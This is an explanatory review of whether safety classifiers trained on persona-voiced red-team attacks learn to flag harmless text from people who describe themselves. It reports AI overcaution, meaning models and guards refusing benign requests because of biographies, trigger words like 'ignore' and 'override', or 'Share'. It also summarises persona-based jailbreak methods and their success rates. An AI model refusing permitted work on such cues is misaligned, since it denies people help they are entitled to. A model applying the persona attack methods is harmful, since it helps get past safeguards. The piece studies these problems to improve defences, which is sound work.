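# Does persona-conditioned red-team data teach safety classifiers demographic shortcuts?

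## What are safety classifiers, attack personas and demographic shortcuts?

A safety classifier, or harm detector, is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Website operators use these models to find abusive comments. Chatbot developers use a newer kind called a guard model, which is usually built on a language model and screens what a user sends to a chatbot or what the chatbot sends back. Based on the guard model's label, the operator's software lets the message through, blocks it, logs it or passes it on for a closer check.

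Guards handle obvious cases with little trouble. The start-up Astroware AI, describing its own guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), says the hard cases are borderline ones, because words about weapons, fraud or self-harm appear in dangerous requests but also in journalism, legal analysis and support for victims. A guard that reacts to the words alone will block people who have ordinary reasons for using them.

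Words that describe people might cause the same problem. Some developers now have language models write attacks in the voices of invented people, each with an age, a job and a family. A classifier trained on those attacks could learn to treat the personal details as a sign of harm, and then flag harmless requests from real people who resemble the invented ones.

### How a guard model gets its training data

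Developers train a classifier by showing it example texts, comparing its outputs with the correct labels, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) use a very simple version of this. They give a language model a conversation and a question, such as whether the user is seeking help with a cyberattack, and ask for a 1 or a 0. The score is the probability of a 1 divided by the combined probability of a 1 and a 0, and the training error depends on that one character. An operator then picks a threshold score above which a text counts as harmful.

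A safety classifier is trained without an explicit description of harm. Any pattern that separates the two labels reduces its training error, including patterns that no person would accept as a reason for the label.

The method needs many examples. Martin and Roger used 50,000 synthetic conversations for each of two kinds of harm, and Astroware's collection contains 1,259,451 prompts. People cannot write text fast enough, so language models write much of it. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers whose training text came from a list of written rules. Under these rules, for example, the company's chatbot, Claude, should help with college chemistry homework but not with making tightly controlled chemicals.

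Some of the harmful examples can come from red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Red-team data consists of prompts written to make a system misbehave, and developers use it to test or train defences. Experts can write these prompts by hand, but *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to use a language model instead: expert work is slow to scale, and long exposure to harmful material distresses the people who do it. For testing, *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed public test set becomes outdated and that a model's training data may already include its contents.

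Machine-written text lacks variety. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that in the training set of WildGuard, an openly available guard model, harmless prompts tend to be questions while harmful prompts tend to be commands. Personas are one attempt to make machine-written text more varied.

### What a persona adds

A persona is an invented person with traits and a background. Developers tell a language model to write in the persona's voice, and the resulting text is persona-conditioned data.

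Someone might ask a chatbot a harmless question such as "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" A model writing as a 34-year-old single mother might produce, "I'm 34 and raising two kids on my own, so the bathroom only gets scrubbed after they're asleep. Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The request is the same, but the persona has added identity markers, which are words, phrases or habits of style that suggest a demographic group. These markers are explicit, but they can also be faint, like a dialect or a turn of phrase more common among older writers.

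Attack personas can be detailed. Deng and colleagues give the personas meant to resemble ordinary users a name, age, sex, ethnicity, race, city and country, political views, religion and total wealth; two of their hand-written examples are a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) includes gender, age, education, marital status, a life story and hobbies. One profile from Lee and colleagues describes a single 27-year-old freelance graphic designer from Toronto who likes role-playing games, and nothing in it suggests harm. Lee and colleagues pair such profiles with harmful strategies at random, so the biography does not indicate what kind of attack will follow.

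All of these teams built personas for testing. Deng's and Morasso's groups test language models, and Lee's group tests harm detectors. Training a detector on the output would be a small further step. Anthropic already names automated red-teaming as a possible source of better training data for its classifiers.

### When a personal detail becomes a shortcut

In machine learning, a "shortcut" is a feature that happens to accompany a label in the training data without being the reason for it. Tasawong and colleagues contrast shortcut features, such as particular keywords, with the intended feature, which is what the writer wants. Guard models do learn shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two training sets in which refusals almost always carried the harmless label, and found that adding a stock refusal to a harmful answer could change a guard model's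 verdict to harmless.

Those accidents involve grammar and stock phrases, so they do not prove that a guard would treat biographies the same way. However, one detail from the WildGuard data is relevant to personas: the word "I" was among the five strongest signs of a harmless prompt, along with the question mark, "What", "How" and "can". People describe themselves in the first person, so a large batch of attacks in the style of the single mother would add many sentences beginning with "I" to the harmful examples.

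A demographic shortcut is a learned link from identity markers to the harmful label that does not depend on the request or statement in the text. A classifier has such a shortcut if it gives the single mother's question about cleaning products a higher harm score because she is a single mother.

Some reactions to personal details are reasonable. "Which shops near me sell beer?" is an everyday question until the writer adds "I'm thirteen." That detail counts as context because it changes what a helpful answer would lead to. By contrast, being a 34-year-old single parent has no effect on which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

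It is not always clear when using personal information counts as a shortcut. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to ignore users' names, which is that a chatbot cannot reliably infer anybody's group from a name. It also gives a reason to use them, since tailoring answers to a likely group may sometimes serve the user better. Disclosures about health are harder to judge. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.3% of harmless tasks when it had no information about the user, 27.8% when it had a biography, and 32.4% when it had a biography and a mental-health disclosure. A developer could perhaps defend extra care toward someone who discloses a mental-health condition, at least for tasks where the condition matters. The rise from the biography alone is much harder to defend, because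 the tasks were harmless. The model doing the tasks made these refusals itself, without a separate guard, so they are evidence that personal context can change a safety decision, but not evidence of how a classifier's training data might cause such a change.

### Who is writing, and whom the text is about

A text can indicate the identity of the person speaking, the person addressed or the person discussed. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates gender by these three roles. In its example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", a woman is speaking to a man.

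Harm detection requires only two roles, speaker identity and target identity. Speaker identity is the group that the writer of a text seems to belong to. The definition relies on how the writer seems because a classifier's only input is the text, and a persona has no real writer behind it. Target identity is the group that a text is about or directed at. For example, "I'm a single mother, which cleaning products should I never mix?" has a speaker identity, while "Why do so many single mothers work nights?" has only a target identity, since anyone could have written it. Eloundou and colleagues draw a related distinction between fairness to the user and fairness to third parties, such as job applicants whom a system ranks.

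The two roles, speaker and person discussed, leave different traces in language, at least for gender. Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier to identify the speaker's gender, and it was 78% accurate. Its accuracy on the gender of the person discussed was 47%, about chance. A classifier trained on the gender of the person discussed transferred better, identifying the speaker's gender with 68% accuracy. Results about one role therefore cannot simply substitute for results about the other, though there is some overlap.

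This matters because most of the older evidence on biased harm detectors concerns targets, partly for practical reasons. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied the content of comments because demographic information about authors and readers is often unavailable. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that hate-speech detectors give text higher scores merely because it mentions certain groups.

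Older work has also looked at the speaker's identity. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reviews studies in which toxicity classifiers were biased against African American English, partly because of who had labelled the training text. In those studies, identity comes through dialect rather than stated facts. Some sentences both name a group and place the writer in it, such as Dixon and colleagues' best-known example, "I am a gay man". Attack personas mostly add details about the speaker, so such sentences are probably the closest precedent for the single mother's question.

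### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as harmful. A false negative is a harmful text that it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful texts that it does not flag. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 messages.

| Messages | Flagged | Let through | Total |
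|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless, with identity markers | 15 (false positives) | 35 | 50 |
| Harmless, without identity markers | 30 (false positives) | 820 | 850 |

The false negative rate is 10 in 100, or 10%. The overall false positive rate is 45 in 900, or 5%, but it is 30% for harmless messages with identity markers and about 3.5% for the rest. The overall rate stays low despite this gap because so few messages have markers.

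Guards differ in which error they make more often. The smaller HaloGuard model averaged 4.3% false positives and 9.5% false negatives over seven test sets. A guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) had 9.05% false positives and 3.30% false negatives, but on a different test set, so these figures don't show which guard is better. Its precision was 99%, meaning that 99% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Together, its error rates and precision imply that the test set had about ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, which raised the precision. If only one message in a hundred were harmful, the same error rates would make roughly nine in ten flags false alarms.

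A false positive affects the person who asked the harmless question, and Anthropic describes the effect as user frustration. It reports that its first classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, while the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live use. Both figures are small, but like the 5% above, they are averages over everyone.

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the classifier flags something. Dixon and colleagues point out that a biased score is clearly harmful if a website deletes every comment above a threshold. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish them as they go, the same bias could get those comments published sooner. In Anthropic's newer system, a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a stronger one, so a false positive at that stage may not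 affect the user.

False negatives affect the people hurt by the harmful text or by the help it obtains, and these errors can also vary by demographic group. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) give two examples from a classifier before they corrected it. The classifier gave a hate score of 0.50 out of 1 to a question about advising someone who is coming out as gay, but only 0.11 to a request for a letter threatening Latinos with violence.

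### The question as a comparison

Suppose a guard trained on persona-conditioned attacks flagged 30% of harmless messages with identity markers and 3.5% of the others. That would be bad for the people concerned, but it would not show that the personas caused the gap. People who describe themselves may ask about more sensitive subjects, such as custody, medication or debt, and their messages are often longer. The guard's underlying language model may also have learned associations with certain groups before any safety training. Even an identity swap, which replaces "single mother" with, say, "married father" and leaves the rest of the message unchanged, can only show whether the finished guard reacts to the marker, not where the reaction came from.

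The question is therefore whether training on persona-conditioned attacks, rather than the same attacks without personas, causes a classifier to make more errors on harmless text that carries identity markers. The cleanest way to answer it is to train two classifiers on the same harmless examples and the same harmful requests, varying only whether the requests are written plainly or in the voices of personas.

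The comparison should also include harmless text without demographic markers, because persona-conditioned attacks might make a classifier stricter with everyone. Suppose the plainly trained classifier flags 8% of harmless texts with markers and 4% of those without, while the persona-trained one flags 15% and 6%. The false positive rate for texts with markers would then be seven percentage points higher. Two of those points match the general rise, and the other five would be the sign of a demographic shortcut.

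## How do demographic details enter machine-written attacks?

To train a classifier on persona-conditioned attacks, a developer invents personas, has a language model write attacks in their voices, keeps the attacks that work, and labels the results. The crudest imbalance arises when the developer uses personas only for the attacks and takes the harmless examples from elsewhere, because nearly every phrase like "as a mother" then appears in a harmful prompt. Using personas for both kinds of prompt can still leave demographic details unevenly spread between them, because each of the four stages lets some kinds of persona through more often than others.

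### Inventing the persona

Language models tend to invent people from a narrow range of demographic groups. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set. The answers did not mention race or gender, yet Llama 3.2-3B produced only white men, 88% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's personas were women, and 99% of GPT-4o's were white. None of the models invented a Muslim or Jewish person.

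That skew alone would not link any demographic group to harm, because it would affect harmful and harmless prompts equally. A link could form if asking for an attacker changes who the model invents. Amidei and colleagues came close to testing this when they altered the answers to give the highest score for "psychoticism", a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the researchers knew of no evidence linking the trait to LGBTQ+ identity. The share stayed below 1% with GPT-3.5 and two Llama models.

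The experiment did not test red-teaming, and the models are now old. Some of the shift may reflect unconventionality rather than hostility, since the altered personas moved toward progressive politics and, with most models, creative jobs. Still, if a developer had asked either of the two affected models to create nasty personas for writing attacks and ordinary personas for writing harmless prompts, most of the non-binary personas could have ended up on the harmful side without the developer noticing.

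Newer models still link traits in stereotyped ways. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, write about 650,000 short stories. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added. They kept pairs in which the added trait appeared with the fixed trait at least twice as often as it did overall, then asked people to rate them. Every model produced at least 20 pairs that raters considered harmful stereotypes. All 23 models gave non-binary characters arts and creative work disproportionately often, and 12 did the same with Jewish characters and finance.

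One remedy is to choose the traits without a language model. In *Tag-First* (2025), Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez describe a program that draws each persona's attributes at random, using probabilities that the developer sets. A language model only turns the finished list into prose. The researchers argue that letting a model invent whole personas skews the population, but they do not measure that skew; the figures above are better evidence for it. Their method could also bring stereotypes back, because a language model discards lists that seem contradictory or very improbable, and stereotypes may affect which lists it discards.

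*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaTeaming, a red-teaming method whose automatic mode invents a persona to suit a particular harmful request. A language model scores how well the new persona and the current one fit the request, and the program keeps whichever scores higher. This produces relevant attacks, but it also matches kinds of people to kinds of harm, which the random pairing used by Lee and colleagues avoids.

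Demographic shortcuts are less of a worry when personas consist mostly of jobs and interests. PersonaTeaming's "expert" personas include a name, age and location but emphasise profession and behaviour. When Deng and colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners to write personas for the 2026 version, ten described themselves. All ten included hobbies, but only six mentioned details such as where they grew up, their profession or their cultural community. A classifier that learned to associate rock climbing with attacks would make mistakes, but it would not be discriminating against a protected group.

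I would not lean on this too heavily, though, because jobs can carry protected traits back in.

The occupation "stay-at-home mom" also specifies a gender and a family situation. *StereoTales* shows that a model given only a job may add other personal details to match it.

### Writing in the persona's voice

A persona's details do not always appear in the finished prompt. In one of PersonaTeaming's examples, a "political strategist" persona turns a sexist request into a question about campaign material. The resulting prompt has a target identity, women, but nothing in it identifies the speaker. In another example, the speaker explicitly introduces herself as a concerned stay-at-home mom who wants arguments for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions.

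Explicit demographic markers, such as "as a mother", are fairly easy to find and count. Stylistic ones, such as dialect, favourite words or apparent schooling, are harder, and they can remain after someone deletes the explicit ones. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) is the classic demonstration. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 2,700 descriptions of imagined people from 15 combinations of race and gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The models' portrayals of Black and white people contained more stereotyped words than human responses to the same prompts. Most of the words that distinguished the groups were positive, such as "resilience" in descriptions of Black women and "petite" in those of Asian women.

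Cheng and colleagues then removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, and trained simple classifiers on the remaining words to distinguish each group from the rest. Average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4's text and 92% for GPT-3.5's. But a classifier that always answered "not this group" would be right 93% of the time with 15 groups of equal size, and 67% of the time with three genders, so the word lists are more convincing evidence than the accuracies.

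Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, still found many of the same words in texts from five newer open models, including "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most non-white ones. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. Giving the model a surname and title, such as "Ms. Hernandez", instead of "a Hispanic woman" nearly eliminated the language switching and reduced the stereotyped vocabulary. So a developer who used group labels for the attacks and names for the harmless prompts would give the two sets different styles, even if both contained the same mix of people.

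These experiments asked models to describe a person, which invites stereotypes. A request about something else leaves less room for them, and neither study measured dialect or apparent schooling. *Tag-First* has a similar limit, but it shows that controlling the demographics of invented people does not control the words used to describe them. Even with gender balanced in advance, the model used "resilient" 110 times for women and 45 times for men.

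Personas can also change how toxic the text is. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 90 personas, mostly historical figures, and collected over half a million outputs. They scored these with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector whose scores run from 0 to 1. When the personas commented on groups, countries and other subjects, male personas averaged 0.26 and female ones 0.22. The type of character mattered much more, with dictators averaging 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15. The researchers balanced the businesspeople by gender but the dictators only by era, so male personas may have scored higher partly because more of them were dictators.

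Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, reused many of these personas on four Chinese models and again found that personas could raise toxicity. They also compared how often the models refused to write anything. Across four models and six prompt wordings, 11 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant gender difference, and in all 11 the models refused female personas more often. If an attack-writing model behaved this way, women's voices would be less common among the harmful examples than among the harmless ones, because a refusal leaves no attack to collect. Any resulting shortcut would make the classifier more likely to flag text in men's voices as harmful.

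### Keeping the attacks that succeed

Red-teamers usually care about the attacks that work, so a developer may keep those and discard the rest. PersonaTeaming shows how uneven this filter can be. Its baseline is RainbowPlus, an existing method that varies the type of harm and the style of attack but uses no personas. Neither paper trains a classifier. Both methods start from a public set of harmful requests, have GPT-4o rewrite them, and send the results to a target model. An attack succeeds if a judge model labels the target's answer unsafe.

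| Persona added to the baseline | Success against GPT-4o (2025) | Average success against six models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 25.7% |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | about 21% |
| Stay-at-home mom (ordinary user) | 13% | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor (ordinary user) | 13% | 13.3% |
| Experts invented to fit the request | 23% | 22.3% |
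| Ordinary users invented to fit the request | 15% | 16.0% |

The main result reported in 2025, a 144% increase in the attack success rate, came from the historical revisionist persona. The two fixed ordinary-user personas barely raised the success rate against GPT-4o, and across six models they did slightly worse than no persona.

If a developer makes 1,000 attempts with the revisionist and 1,000 with the stay-at-home mom, and keeps the successes, the 2026 success rates would yield 257 harmful prompts from the revisionist and 143 from the mother. If the developer then adds 200 harmless prompts from each, 56% of the revisionist's prompts would be harmful but only 42% of the mother's. Equal numbers of attempts would thus produce an uneven data set, though in this case the ordinary person, the mother, would look safer.

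The filter can also change which of a persona's prompts survive. In 2025, Deng and colleagues compared successful and failed prompts using TF-IDF, a standard method for finding terms that distinguish one body of text from another. For the stay-at-home mom persona, the ten most distinctive terms in the successful prompts included "homemade", "secretly" and "mom discreetly". The attacks that worked therefore contained traces of the persona, including a phrase that links motherhood to concealment.

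This is thin evidence for a general pattern. Only one of the ten terms names an identity, while several, such as "1920s" and "great depression", come from setting the request in the past. The lists for automatically generated personas contain words like "narrative" and "convince" but no clear identity terms. Deng and colleagues (2026) conclude that demographic and everyday details mainly make prompts more varied, while stated motives and goals seem to make them succeed. If so, selecting for successful prompts mostly favours personas with a motive, and demographic details are kept only when they belong to such a persona. The researchers also advise red-teamers to report failed personas as well as successful ones, which would make this selection visible.

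### Labelling what is left

Rewriting can change what a prompt asks for, so an attack that began as a harmful request may no longer be one. The easiest policy is to label every surviving attack harmful anyway, because of the original request. For example, the stay-at-home mom's request for arguments in favour of keeping a gun at home counted as a successful attack, yet many people would see it as ordinary political advocacy. Labelling it harmful would add a prompt to the harmful examples that explicitly mentions motherhood but contains little harmful content.

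Labelling prompts with the judge model's verdict creates a different problem, because the judge rates the target model's answer, not the prompt. At the 2025 success rates, 87% of the mother's prompts and 72% of the revisionist's would be labelled harmless because GPT-4o answered them safely, even though all of them came from harmful requests.

A developer could instead have a model judge the prompts directly, but then the classifier inherits the judge's biases. Deng and colleagues warn that their judge, which was also GPT-4o, may be unreliable on subjective questions involving marginalised communities. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) gives a similar warning about model judges, citing earlier work on how models rate offensive language.

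In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues had 247 people in Britain and the same 23 models rate how harmful each stereotype was. The ratings broadly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical ordering. But the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as more harmful. A judge that rated stereotypes this way might label an insult to women harmful and let a comparable insult to immigrants pass, which would skew the labels by target identity. The ratings do not show whether a judge would also treat a request differently because the writer mentions being a woman or an immigrant.

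## When would a classifier learn to treat those details as signs of harm?

An uneven data set makes a demographic shortcut possible but does not guarantee one. The classifier will learn the shortcut only if personal details help it sort the training examples better than it could from the requests alone. That depends on both the counts in the data and the model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, a persona marker such as "as a mother" appears in 600 of the harmful prompts and 60 of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 6%, or 10.

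Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, uses these ratios directly. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Log-odds of zero mean a 0.5 probability of harm, and negative log-odds mean the prompt is probably harmless. Each feature of the prompt adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so the marker adds ln 10, or about 2.30.

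Suppose the rest of a harmless prompt gives log-odds of harm of −1.5, or a probability of 0.18. The marker raises the log-odds to 0.80 and the probability to 0.69. If the operator's threshold is 0.5, the classifier flags a prompt it would otherwise have let through.

A missing marker also changes the score. Of the harmful prompts, 40% have no marker, compared with 94% of the harmless ones. That ratio is 0.43, so a missing marker subtracts about 0.85 from the score. An attack without a marker that would otherwise score 0.5 (a probability of 0.62) drops to −0.35 (0.41), and the classifier misses it. The imbalance that causes false positives for people who describe themselves therefore also causes false negatives for attackers who don't.

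Some harm detectors behave rather like naive Bayes, although guard models are far more complex. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of language models and compared them with naive Bayes classifiers that counted words and short phrases. On new prompts from the same data sets, the detectors were at least 98% accurate, and most of the naive Bayes classifiers exceeded 95%. The researchers then made the prompts harmless but kept their sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The detectors still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts.

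Naive Bayes exaggerates the effect of related features because it adds them up as if they were unrelated. If "mother", "my kids" and "school run" each had a ratio of 10 and always appeared together, it would add 2.30 three times. A classifier that learns from whole prompts can avoid this double counting. It could also give the marker no weight if the request alone determined the label.

### When the marker adds information

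*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this condition in its formal definition of a shortcut, which requires that, during training, the feature carry information about the label that the core feature (here, the request) lacks.

If the request fully determined the label and the classifier read every request correctly, the biography would add nothing, even with counts of 600 and 60. But classifiers misread some requests. Suppose a classifier reads 90% of them correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the marker. A request that it reads as harmless starts at log-odds of −2.20, and the marker's 10-to-1 imbalance raises that to about 0.1, just enough for a flag. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, the same request starts at −4.60 and ends at −2.29, a probability of 0.09, which is too low for a flag.

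The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut features. This is a particular problem for red-team data, because attackers often try to disguise what they want. Wrong labels would add to the noise.

The strength of the imbalance also matters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found in experiments that neural networks picked up a shortcut more easily when it correlated more strongly with the true label. In the worked example, if 300 harmless prompts carried the marker instead of 60, the ratio would fall to 2. The marker would then add only 0.69, so the harmless prompt would stay well below the threshold.

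Classifiers can favour a less reliable feature if it is more prominent. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data sets in which a core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature was less reliable but much more prominent. Small neural networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, for instance when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as prominent as the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, and adding layers increased it. An image-recognition network shown pictures of a circle and a square also favoured the larger shape, even when that shape predicted the label less reliably.

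Persona details can be prominent in a similar way. In the single mother's question about cleaning products, most of the words describe her life, and the request is one short sentence. The marker in the worked example would sort only 77% of the training prompts correctly by itself, so a good reading of the request should be more accurate. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier might sometimes rely on the marker anyway, although networks trained on artificial data are very different from a guard model.

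The 400 harmful prompts without the marker and the 60 harmless ones with it should discourage a classifier from learning the shortcut. But *Navigating Shortcuts* warns that a model with more parameters than it needs may memorise such exceptions and keep using the shortcut elsewhere. That would make large guards more vulnerable, yet Feng and colleagues found that larger guards were generally less affected by the refusal shortcut than smaller ones from the same family. It is therefore unclear whether using a larger model would reduce the problem or make it worse.

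### What the model learned beforehand

A guard usually starts as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of general text, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on labelled examples. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides about it. A model that already represents parenthood or nationality clearly would need less evidence to connect either one with a label.

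A theoretical analysis in *LEVI* (2024) shows how a model can keep an association from pretraining when the fine-tuning data lacks the relevant feature, while also learning a new association from that data. A classifier fine-tuned on persona attacks could therefore learn to treat being a mother as a sign of harm and still associate harm with some group that the personas never included.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) found that on two classification tasks, reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to reduce discrimination after fine-tuning. Biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining disparities, which is a reason to worry about uneven persona data. However, changing how often terms and labels appeared together had little effect on pretrained models. A guard may therefore follow the counts in its training data less closely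 than naive Bayes does, and balancing those counts may do less to fix a shortcut.

### Could varied personas prevent the shortcut?

The worked example unrealistically repeats the same marker 600 times. Real persona data might include a nurse in Leeds, a retired farmer and a student who has just moved abroad, with each detail appearing only a few times. This variety may well protect the classifier from learning shortcuts.

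Developers often have naive Bayes add one to every count so that a single chance appearance does not carry too much weight. A phrase that occurs in two harmful prompts and no harmless ones then has a ratio of 3, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. This raises the harmless prompt from −1.5 to −0.40, a probability of 0.40, so it still gets through. A detail that never appeared in training adds nothing.

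Varied personas could also make the request easier to learn. If the nurse, the farmer and the student all ask for the same dangerous thing, the request is what their prompts have in common. This fits the explanation of a different shortcut in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which attributes false refusals to attack examples that follow too few patterns. Feng and colleagues similarly found that guards trained on more varied safe answers had a much weaker refusal shortcut, although those guards may have differed from the others in more than their data.

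A classifier may also rely on other easy signals instead of personal details. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal features. A simple model identified a prompt's source data set from those features with 96.6% accuracy. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the malicious-prompt classifier, 28% were shortcuts that did not generalize across data sets. If one program writes all the persona attacks, its stock phrasing may separate them from harmless prompts better than age or job does, in which case the classifier would learn a shortcut based on phrasing rather than demographics.

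These arguments are weaker against a shortcut based on self-description in general than against one based on a single narrow group. A language model can recognise that "as a mother" and "I'm a nurse in Leeds" are both self-descriptions, and however varied the personas are, self-description appears in 600 harmful prompts and 60 harmless ones. A classifier that learned this broader pattern would raise its scores for anyone who offered personal background. Comparing groups with each other could miss the problem, because replacing "mother" with "farmer" would not change the score.

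Rarity also offers less protection as the training set grows. Suppose the set has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, and a phrase appears in 20 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. After adding one to each count, the ratio is 7 and the phrase adds 1.95. That raises the harmless prompt's score from −1.5 to 0.45, a probability of 0.61, so the classifier flags it. But a larger set would also contain more examples of each kind of request, so the classifier might read requests better and rely less on the phrase.

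Neural networks can learn from much rarer cues than this. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a visual pattern to a few training images from one class, then measured how often the pattern made the network noticeably more confident that a test image belonged to that class. When the pattern was strong random noise, altering one to three images in a training set of at least 50,000 had a clear effect. This is evidence against assuming that a rare cue is harmless, but the pattern was identical each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network would learn from hundreds of different biographies.

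### Shortcuts that safety training has produced

Lopsided safety data has already taught models to refuse harmless requests because of a single word. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. In VLGuard, a data set for teaching such models to refuse harmful requests, "what" opens more than 80% of the safe queries, while "share" appears only in unsafe ones.

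The researchers reworded harmless queries to begin with "Share" and gave them to a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on VLGuard. Its refusal rate rose from 4.48% to 91.76%. The original model refused 0.36% of the queries before and after the rewording, so the sensitivity to "Share" came from the safety fine-tuning. Hiding the word from the fine-tuned model also made it less likely to refuse.

Another comparison suggests that the labels are the cause. Chen and colleagues tried two training methods that used the unsafe queries without pairing them with refusals. After the same rewording, those models refused only 7.56% and 11.69% of the harmless queries. This is good evidence that a model can learn an irrelevant cue when it is paired with a safety label. However, the imbalance was extreme, since the word never appeared in the safe examples, while the marker in the worked example appears there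 60 times.

A model can also overreact to words that do have some connection with harm. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired 150 harmful prompts with 150 harmless ones that kept the same sensitive vocabulary. A reasoning model with standard safety training refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, looked for a similar effect in agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as file access. A document or web page that an agent reads may contain text meant to redirect it. Defences such as StruQ and SecAlign therefore fine-tune the model on examples of attacks and ordinary content. Words like "ignore", "override" and "bypass" are common in the attacks but rare in the ordinary examples.

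Li and Zhao tested these defences on 61 harmless passages of technical documentation containing such words. Llama-3-8B refused none of the passages without a defence, but it refused 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. The undefended model also refused 82.7% of 289 attacks, many of which avoided the usual trigger words, compared with 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. In the worked example too, harmless text with the cue looks more harmful and harmful text without it looks less harmful.

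StruQ refused about 70% of the passages whether or not they concerned security. SecAlign refused 14 of the 31 security passages but only 1 of the 30 others, so it apparently reacted to trigger words mainly when the passage was about security. A persona detail could similarly raise the score of a question about medication but have no effect on one about cooking.

The headline rates overstate how often these failures happen, because Li and Zhao chose test items that exposed them. They chose harmless passages that an undefended model handled and a defended model refused, which explains the undefended model's perfect score. For 160 of the attacks, they used the opposite criterion. Li and colleagues' earlier paper gives a better idea of the usual effect, since it tested the same defences on 113 harmless prompts with trigger words from an existing benchmark.

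| Version of Llama 3 | Refused in Li and colleagues' 113 prompts | Refused in Li and Zhao's 61 selected passages |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| StruQ | 12.4% | 70.5% |
| SecAlign | 15.9% | 24.6% |

The increases on the benchmark were much smaller and did not always occur. When Li and colleagues used Mistral instead of Llama 3, SecAlign refused none of the 113 prompts.

They also tested five separate classifiers that screen prompts for attacks, which are closer to guard models. Removing the trigger words eliminated more than half of ProtectAIv2's false positives (the rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%) but almost none of Deepset's (87.6% to 86.7%).

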